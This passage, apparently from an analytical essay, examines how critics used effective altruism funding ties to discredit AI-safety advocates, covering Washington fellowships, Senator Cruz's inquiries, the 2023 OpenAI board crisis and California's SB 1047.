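*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, the last article of the year, published by Politico on 30 December, relied much more on guilt by association. It described effective altruists in Washington as a "small army", quoted critics who called the movement a cult, and mentioned group houses and polyamory. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said that members tended to go by three initials, "like SBF".

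Initials and living arrangements have no bearing on whether AI could help someone make a pathogen. But Connell also said that managers at a Johns Hopkins health security centre had pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. If true, this would matter a great deal, because it would mean the money had shaped the findings. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant, and that none of its grants from that donor were for existential risks.

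In the same article, Raji said that a study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding had credited language models with information about biological weapons that anyone could find on Google. Her objection did not depend on who funded the study. It was a fair reason to doubt the study in 2023, but it applies less well to later models, because by 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, responded to the general complaint about evidence by saying that data on catastrophes are scarce because the catastrophes have not happened. He recalled that critics had called the group's pandemic work speculative before COVID-19.

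Legislators in the article had mixed views:

- **Cory Booker** worried about the lack of diversity among "tech bros" and gave priority to harms already under way, but said he was concerned about "those existential things" too.
- **Ted Lieu**, a California Democrat in the House, was unsure whether the danger was real. He believed the people warning of it were sincere, and wondered why they did not also lobby him about biased facial recognition.
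- **Chuck Schumer** said that experts disagreed, but that with a risk so severe "we can't take the risk".

None of them argued that the source of the warnings' funding proved the danger unreal. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher, did react to the association. He had stopped describing his work as "AI safety" because effective altruists had made it "a tainted word", though he continued under another name to work on the safety of systems.

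### Fellows with company money

Bordelon (2023) also scrutinised company money in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, which described a second group of AI fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed them in the Senate in October 2023. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the programme over dinner in July and asked friends at tech companies for money.

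| | Horizon | AAAS rapid response group |
|---|---|---|
| AI fellows in late 2023 | More than a dozen, in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Six, all in the Senate |
| Money | Mainly Open Philanthropy at first | About 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia; the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals |
| Funders' role in choosing fellows | None, according to Horizon and Open Philanthropy | None, according to AAAS |
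| Offices with fellows from both | Heinrich, Rounds | Heinrich, Rounds |

Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 for the new programme. Stretton objected to the company money as firmly as to Horizon's, and compared it to large banks paying for staff on the Senate Banking Committee. The companies had a more direct financial interest in the rules than Open Philanthropy did. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden defended outside fellowships as "essential" because Congress pays for too few experts of its own.

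Officials' later inquiries focused on Open Philanthropy's side, partly because Cruz asked about federal agencies, while the AAAS group worked in the Senate. But companies have many other ways to reach legislators. Lazzaro reported that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026 to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Anyone who rejects a warning because a donor helped pay the adviser should be at least as suspicious of reassurance from a company-funded adviser.

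### The same questions in London

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), published on 30 October, two days before Rishi Sunak's government opened its AI Safety Summit, alleged conflicts of interest among the British government's advisers. It focused on Paul Christiano, who advised the Frontier AI Taskforce and had worked at OpenAI until 2021. Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and was sharing a home with Karnofsky, when it gave OpenAI its $30 million. The responsible department did not reply when asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

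The campaign group behind the investigation also examined Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) reported that Clifford was on sabbatical from an investment company whose backers included two co-founders of DeepMind. That raises a question about conflicts of interest regardless of any link to effective altruism.

According to Computer Weekly, the taskforce's advisory board also included the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Yoshua Bengio. That membership fits less well with the idea that one movement had captured the taskforce. The summit went ahead, and the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

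### The House committee and the NIST grants

Biden's order assigned much of its technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an American AI Safety Institute. On 14 December 2023 a bipartisan group of six House Science Committee members wrote to NIST about its planned research grants. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that NIST had told committee staff it intended to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. The members complained that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

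The letter did not name the groups. Two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one of them, and that members and staff were worried about its ties to Open Philanthropy. One source worked for a large technology company, which may have had its own reasons to discredit RAND. The letter's footnotes did cite a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. The letter's known complaints were about competition, openness and quality, which are all proper concerns for a committee that oversees public research money.

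The members' later actions suggest that they wanted a better-run institute and had not dismissed the danger. In February 2024 three of the six, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined a request to give it another $10 million, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Schumer announced in March that NIST would get up to $10 million. After a hearing in May the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, asked in writing why the institute needed $50 million and why its plans had taken so long. Neither he nor Lofgren, the senior Democrat, raised RAND or its donors in the questions that NIST (2024) answered. Tech Policy Press reported that in September the committee approved a bill to create a federal centre to evaluate the safety of AI systems.

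The loss of the RAND grant is the most plausible harm from the affair. After the letter, NIST said it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". But NIST never confirmed that it had chosen RAND, so it is unclear whether there was a grant to lose. Holding a competition would also have been a sensible response to the complaint about procedure, whoever RAND's donors were.

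### Christiano's appointment

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to the new institute. The sources said that managers had rushed the hiring and that staff feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that the order required. Kaushik also sympathised with the staff, because NIST was used to careful measurement and nobody had an established way to measure hypothetical dangers. That was a good reason to insist on published methods and outside checks for any appointee, with or without ties to effective altruism.

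On 16 April Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, appointed Christiano head of AI safety anyway. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, she called him and four other appointees "the best in their fields". An opinion article in The Daily Beast treated his appointment and RAND's funding as part of one pattern of influence by a movement that spread "AI doom narratives". The funding could justify a close look at the institute's work, but it could not show that the warnings about AI were unfounded.

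### Senator Cruz's letters

Cruz used the reporting more directly than any other legislator. On 1 July 2024 he asked four agencies about outside-funded staff, as the Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. His letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cited Politico's October article for the claim that fellows were serving their funders. He asked for each person's name, title, duties and written agreement. These requests were reasonable, since the law left no central record.

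Cruz's conclusions went further than his evidence. Because Moskovitz was paying some fellows, Cruz wrote that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook, but its parent company, Meta, was lobbying against the kind of rules his grantees favoured. In the September letter to RAND, Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, but neither company controlled it. In the letter, Cruz also accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media.

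FedScoop reports that Cruz wrote to the attorney general about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, on 21 November, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. He argued that the Centre should have registered as a foreign agent, because people in Britain ran it while its staff lobbied officials in Washington and helped to organise a conference in San Francisco. Whether it had to register was a fair legal question, but a failure to register would not make its research wrong.

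The extracts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) do not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy. Cruz accused the Centre of focusing on "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had complained that people in this network neglected such harms. Over five months, Cruz linked advocates of AI safety to big technology companies, censorship and foreign governments, while his objection to Biden's order stayed the same. This suggests that he opposed the regulation before he looked for associations that would discredit its advocates.

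### What changed afterwards

No congressional office is known to have dismissed a Horizon fellow because of the reports. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Another Moskovitz foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant.

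Moskovitz, the donor, made the clearest concession. In 2025 he transferred his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, the Washington Examiner reported. The transfer addressed his personal profit, but a charity that owns shares in an AI company still has an interest in how the company does. The attacks continued, and that November Trump's AI adviser David Sacks complained of Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money", according to Fortune (2025).

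Biden signed the order, including the section RAND had helped draft, 17 days after Politico's first article. Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office in January 2025. A month later, news organisations reported that his administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST. Fortune (2025) expected this to end the AI Safety Institute, although the planned cuts were part of a much wider reduction in federal staff. RAND's funding gave Republicans another argument against the order. But Cruz also attacked the order as a threat to free speech and American innovation, and he would probably have done so even if Open Philanthropy had never funded RAND.

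## The OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, five weeks after Politico's first article on donor-funded AI fellows, the board of OpenAI fired Sam Altman, who had become the public face of AI. Many commentators soon blamed the directors' beliefs, which made effective altruism part of a much bigger news story. Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons came out later, some of it under oath, so that first explanation can now be checked.

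### Five days

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. Three of its six members worked for the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

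Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples and did not mention any danger from AI.

Brockman resigned the same day. By Monday the board had chosen its second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a job, and most of the staff were threatening to follow him there. They were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because the firing had derailed a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

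### The first explanation

The board's vague statement left people to guess why it had fired Altman. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of a British effective altruist charity. On 18 November, *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reported in the Washington Post that some employees saw Altman's commercial push as a betrayal of OpenAI's mission.

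Investors and executives were blunter. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, complained in The Information about the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and said free doctors for everyone were at stake. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who was advising Altman, also blamed rogue effective altruists. Khosla and Lehane both had an interest in an explanation that cleared Altman. *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested that the real story might be the board's worries about AI safety, which it traced to effective altruism's influence in Silicon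 Valley.

A jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November, and several writers connected his case to the OpenAI crisis. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, began by noting that FTX and OpenAI both had a founder named Sam. He admitted that nobody could be sure how much the movement had contributed to the firing, but thought it "a safe bet" that the affair would make effective altruism less popular. He also saw "cult-like behavior" in Sutskever, who had burned a wooden effigy of an unaligned AI. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* noted that the crisis came weeks after the conviction and called it another blow to the movement. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* said the movement's reputation had "cratered" along with Bankman-Fried's fortunes.

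Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, a newsletter article written within days of Altman's return, objected to this. It pointed out that the news site Semafor had brought up Bankman-Fried in its account of the firing without disclosing that he had invested $10 million in the site. It also argued that the comparison was almost backwards, because effective altruists had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty, whereas two OpenAI directors with ties to the movement had tried to remove a chief executive they did not trust.

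It was reasonable to ask whether the directors' beliefs had influenced their decision, because a director who thinks AI might kill everyone could well want to slow a company down. But even if that had been their sole motive, it would have shown only that they took the danger seriously, and perhaps that they were bad at running a company.

### What the directors were worried about

Shear issued the first denial on 20 November, saying he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The review found that the decision came from a "loss of trust", not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale judged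 that the board's original statement had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The review cannot settle the matter alone. OpenAI never released the full report, and the review was the work of a board committee formed after Altman's return. A company selling AI also has a commercial interest in announcing that nobody had been worried about the safety of its products.

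The former directors' accounts mostly agree with it, though. Toner told an interviewer in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on safety (Fortune, 2024). She said the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him by then.

More evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records seven hours of questioning in October 2025. Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he thought they should dismiss Altman. He had been considering Altman's dismissal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him.

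Sutskever was unlikely to have joined a plot by Toner, since he had thought her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish and had at one point supported removing her from the board. Most of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In testimony that a jury heard in 2026, Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

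| Director who voted to fire Altman | Ties to effective altruism | Part in the firing |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | None known, though he shared the fear of advanced AI | Raised concerns with Toner, wrote the memo, recommended dismissal |
| D'Angelo | On the board of Dustin Moskovitz's software company; no mentions on the Effective Altruism Forum | Probably asked Sutskever for the memo |
| Toner | Former Open Philanthropy employee; 87 mentions on the Forum | Discussed dismissal with the other outside directors |
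| McCauley | On the board of an effective altruist charity; 24 mentions on the Forum | Received the memo and shared the doubts about Altman's honesty |

Obsolete's mention counts are a crude measure, but they fit the rest of the evidence. Removing Altman took four votes out of six, so it required the votes of both the two effective altruists and the two other board members who supported it.

Sutskever's testimony deserves some weight because it went against his interests. He still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. But his memo was weaker than its length suggests, because he had taken Murati's word for many of its claims and had not spoken to several of the people it named. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

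### Which parts held up

The claim that the directors were inexperienced has held up best. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". WilmerHale found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry, had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company. These mistakes don't depend on effective altruism, and D'Angelo and Sutskever made them too, though both had co-founded companies worth billions of dollars.

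Safety did play a part, but a different one from what Armstrong imagined. According to one section of the memo, Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether it had done so. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors doubted what Altman told them and whether they could really oversee the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The directors seem to have feared AI enough to need a chief executive they could believe. WilmerHale's distinction between safety and trust is therefore less clear than it looks, but the directors' concern was still far from a plan to stop AI development.

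Two episodes from the weekend after the firing fit the "doomer" account better. In the first, executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. The remark circulated that week, and Sutskever later confirmed it. It sounded fanatical to people with shares in the company. But OpenAI had promised to put humanity ahead of its investors, and a director who took that promise seriously had to be able to imagine closing the company.

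The other episode was a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive director, though he did not know which side had made the first approach. The talks ended almost at once. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about ties linking Toner to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy to Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky to his wife, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. It is fair to ask about a possible conflict of interest when a director favours a merger with a rival. However, the proposal came after the vote, and the ties do not include Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for a year and was "very unhappy" about the merger.

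Altman disputes the board's account. He told the jury he had "doubts that was the full reason" for his dismissal, the Daily Journal reported. He also described himself in testimony as an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). The trial did not decide who was right. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and the judge accepted that finding.

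### What politicians made of it

Some commentators concluded from the crisis that people who fear AI are too reckless to be trusted with power over it. Others drew the opposite lesson, that companies cannot govern themselves, since a board built to resist investors had given way to them in five days. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* took the second view, blaming "the unfettered force of raw money power".

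The clearest examples from politicians also support the second lesson. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and France, Germany and Italy had just proposed letting the makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Reuters that the drama at OpenAI showed "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for the most powerful models. Benifei already wanted binding rules before the board fired Altman, so the crisis probably didn't change his mind but gave him a better argument.

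Senate leader Chuck Schumer held his forum on "doomsday scenarios" two weeks after Altman's return. He could have dropped the subject if he had thought the crisis made it disreputable.

Toner and McCauley argued for regulation in The Economist in May 2024, saying that self-governance could not withstand the pressure to make profits. Jan Leike's resignation that month helped their case. He had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's subcommittee called Toner as a witness at a hearing on the views of AI insiders. Margaret Mitchell, one of the pause letter's sharpest critics, also testified. Blumenthal and Hawley already distrusted AI companies, so a director who had tried to fire the head of one was a useful witness to them despite her ties to effective altruism.

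The public seems to have barely noticed effective altruism's role in the crisis. In its surveys, Rethink Priorities found no rise in awareness of the movement between October 2023, a month before the crisis, and the summer of 2024. Awareness would probably have risen if many people had absorbed the weeks of headlines about an effective altruist coup.

### Dropping the label

The reaction inside the AI industry was much stronger. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the day after the deal to bring Altman back, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, wrote to his staff criticising the movement's "self righteousness" and people who worried too much about an AI doomsday. OpenAI had distanced itself from the movement even before the crisis, saying that none of its directors were effective altruists. Obsolete rejected that claim outright because of Toner's and McCauley's ties to the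 movement.

Anthropic had more ties to effective altruism to explain. Its early investors included Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and Karnofsky joined its staff in January 2025. Two months later, Wired asked Daniela Amodei about the movement. "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," she said. "I don't identify with that terminology." She thought the term was "a bit outdated". Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to William MacAskill, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization".

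Some effective altruists were annoyed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA", took its title from the OpenAI board's words about Altman. It noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the Giving What We Can pledge early on and had lived with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano while advising Open Philanthropy.

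Daniela Amodei says she does not identify with the effective altruism label, and that may well be true. It is harder to believe that someone married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy knows little about the movement. Anthropic had good reason to avoid the subject because opponents were using the label to dismiss whatever its leaders said about AI. But if its leaders are evasive about ties that anyone can look up, people have some reason to trust them less about safety tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

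## California's SB 1047, 2024

In 2024 the dispute over who was behind the warnings reached a state legislature. In February Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to guard against catastrophes. One of its three co-sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps draft it. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Opponents had attacked both the bill and its backers, and officials left extensive records that make it possible to check which attacks they took up.

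### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. A fine-tuned (further trained) version of a covered model also counted if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from June, so the bill would have covered no model then on the market.

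The bill required developers to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets removed, all before training it. Before releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and required companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power to identify their customers.

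A critical harm was any of the following:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity.

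The first two items come from the misuse argument and the third from the loss-of-control argument, but people could support all three without believing that AI might cause human extinction. The $500 million threshold is one two-thousandth of the $1 trillion in damage in Carlsmith's fourth step toward an existential catastrophe. The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which addressed Deborah Raji's complaint that researchers had credited language models with facts that were already on Google.

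If a violation caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, that meant at most $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages.

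### Ten versions and six votes

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an April staff analysis by the state Senate Judiciary Committee, describes an early one. The biggest changes came in June, when the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote much of the bill, and in August, shortly before the final votes.

| | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
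| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | Same as June |
| Main standard | Rule out dangerous abilities, or add safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives | Only what the developer controls | Same as June |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory every year from 2026 |
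| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, with reports to the attorney general |
| Developer's declaration | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement with no perjury clause |
| Basis for penalties | Development cost, excluding labour | Same as March | Cost of computing power |

Most of these changes made the bill easier on developers, though the audit requirement became stricter. Under the March version, developers would judge, before training a model, whether they could rule out its having dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly committee also found the provision confusing and removed it. Anthropic asked for several of the August changes and then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably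 outweighed its costs.

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and LegiScan's *CA SB1047* record these votes:

| Date | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 3 |
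| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 |

Some reports from that week give other totals for the Assembly vote. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives 41–9, while *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives 49–15. Assembly members can add or change their votes after the roll call, which probably explains the differences.

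Large majorities are weaker evidence of legislators' beliefs in California than in Congress, because Democrats there hold most of the seats and rarely vote against one another's bills. The change in Senate opposition is more informative. It rose from one vote in May to nine in August, even though the amendments had mostly weakened the bill. The bill had become more controversial over the summer, the same period as the industry's campaign and the attacks on the sponsors.

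### Objections to the bill itself

The hardest technical problem concerned open-weight models. Meta and some other companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter the models. An early version of the bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, which alarmed these companies because they cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The June amendments fixed this by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls.

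Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, was harder to deal with. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for altered copies until someone had fine-tuned them with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over so wide a range. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, while GPT-4 had learned from 13 trillion, according to a leak that the staff warned might be unreliable.

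The final bill eased the burden on developers by requiring reasonable care instead of a guarantee. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot stop others from training the safeguards out of it. If the model would be dangerous without them, reasonable care might mean not publishing the weights. Supporters saw this as the purpose of the bill, while Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, saw it as a reason to reject it. He warned lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" that start-ups use and would depend on standards that did not exist (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

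A related dispute was over who should pay when someone misuses a model. The Chamber argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. Wiener replied at the June hearing that people could already sue developers for negligence over harms of any size (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). Only the attorney general could sue under his bill, but Wiener told Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, that it would not stop other lawsuits. The bill would therefore have added to developers' legal exposure, though by less than many of them feared. Wiener said he had turned down requests for a licensing system, lawsuits by private citizens, and strict liability, which would have made developers pay even if they had acted reasonably.

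Critics also objected to using size as a measure of danger. The Chamber's coalition of trade associations wrote in April that smaller models could pose much greater risks than large ones, and that the threshold would be out of date within a year. Wiener answered that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. He argued that developers should test models larger than any yet built because nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in them. On that view, size determines which models to test, and the tests would show whether they are dangerous. This seems a sensible start, but it leaves out small models designed specifically for biology.

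The broadest objection was that the bill would drive innovation out of California. The opposition's first witness at the June hearing, who ran a weather-forecasting company in San Diego, admitted that the bill would not cover the company's model. But the witness feared that rules for large models would hurt the small companies that build on them, and that the company might one day spend $100 million on training. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, estimated that safety testing took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, or at most a few percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The estimate did not include legal fees or the cost of a delayed release.

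Many of the largest developers had already promised to do such tests. The April analysis quotes Sam Altman telling the US Senate that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including testing before release. SB 1047 would have required less than the licensing agency Altman had proposed at the same hearing, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government, which is a reasonable position but also fits Richard Blumenthal's complaint about industries that favour rules only in general.

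OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that its leaders warned of catastrophe to achieve regulatory capture. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers included Google and Meta, told the committee that the bill would entrench the largest companies. Its backers would have had little reason to fight the bill if they had expected to benefit from that entrenchment.

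### Attacks on its backers

Opponents could easily connect the bill to effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety had received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.5 million from FTX. The supporters listed in the April analysis also included Redwood Research, FAR AI and student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, all from the small alignment research community.

Several critics focused on that connection. In July, the libertarian magazine Reason ran an article called "The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI". Yann LeCun of Meta blamed the regulation of AI research on a "handful of delusional think-tanks". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against the bill. A year earlier, its co-founder Marc Andreessen had compared the movement worried about AI risk to an apocalyptic cult.

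Business opponents mostly argued about the bill itself. Y Combinator, the start-up investor run by Garry Tan, organised a letter from more than 100 young companies. The companies argued that people who abuse AI tools should be responsible for the misuse, which is the Chamber's point about liability. The trade associations never mentioned effective altruism either in the extracts that the two committees printed. They had put their main objections in writing by early April, before the attacks on the sponsors became prominent, so those attacks cannot have turned the industry against the bill.

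The funding deserved disclosure. But a donor who fears AI catastrophe will naturally fund groups that want laws to prevent it, just as AI companies fund groups that don't want them. The donations would matter more if they had led to a provision that benefited the donors at the public's expense, but critics did not identify one that benefited Open Philanthropy.

The other two sponsors also make it harder to treat the bill as the work of one movement. One, Economic Security California Action, belongs to a network best known for promoting guaranteed incomes. It backed SB 1047 partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled so much of the computing power that start-ups need. The other, Encode Justice, is a youth group that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager in San Jose. California's branch of the Service Employees International Union also supported the bill.

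### The dispute over Dan Hendrycks

In July, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had a stake in Gray Swan, a new company that sold tools for testing the safety of AI models. SB 1047 would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year. Pirate Wires argued that Hendrycks was promoting a law that would create customers for a company he had helped found.

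This criticism passes two of Walton's three questions about attacks on a person. The financial stake was real, and it was relevant because its holder was asking legislators to pass the law. This was a better criticism than any of those about effective altruism. It could justify looking more closely at the audit requirement, but not doubting that AI could help someone build a weapon.

The two committee analyses show how audits became compulsory. The March version of the bill required developers to arrange audits only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute then recommended compulsory audits, arguing that big technology companies should not be "grading their own homework", and the Senate committee's staff relayed the suggestion. The Assembly committee added compulsory audits to the bill in June. According to these documents, the idea came from another nonprofit and legislative staff.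 The center may still have argued for it in private, and the final text moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026, a change that any company hoping to sell audits would have welcomed.

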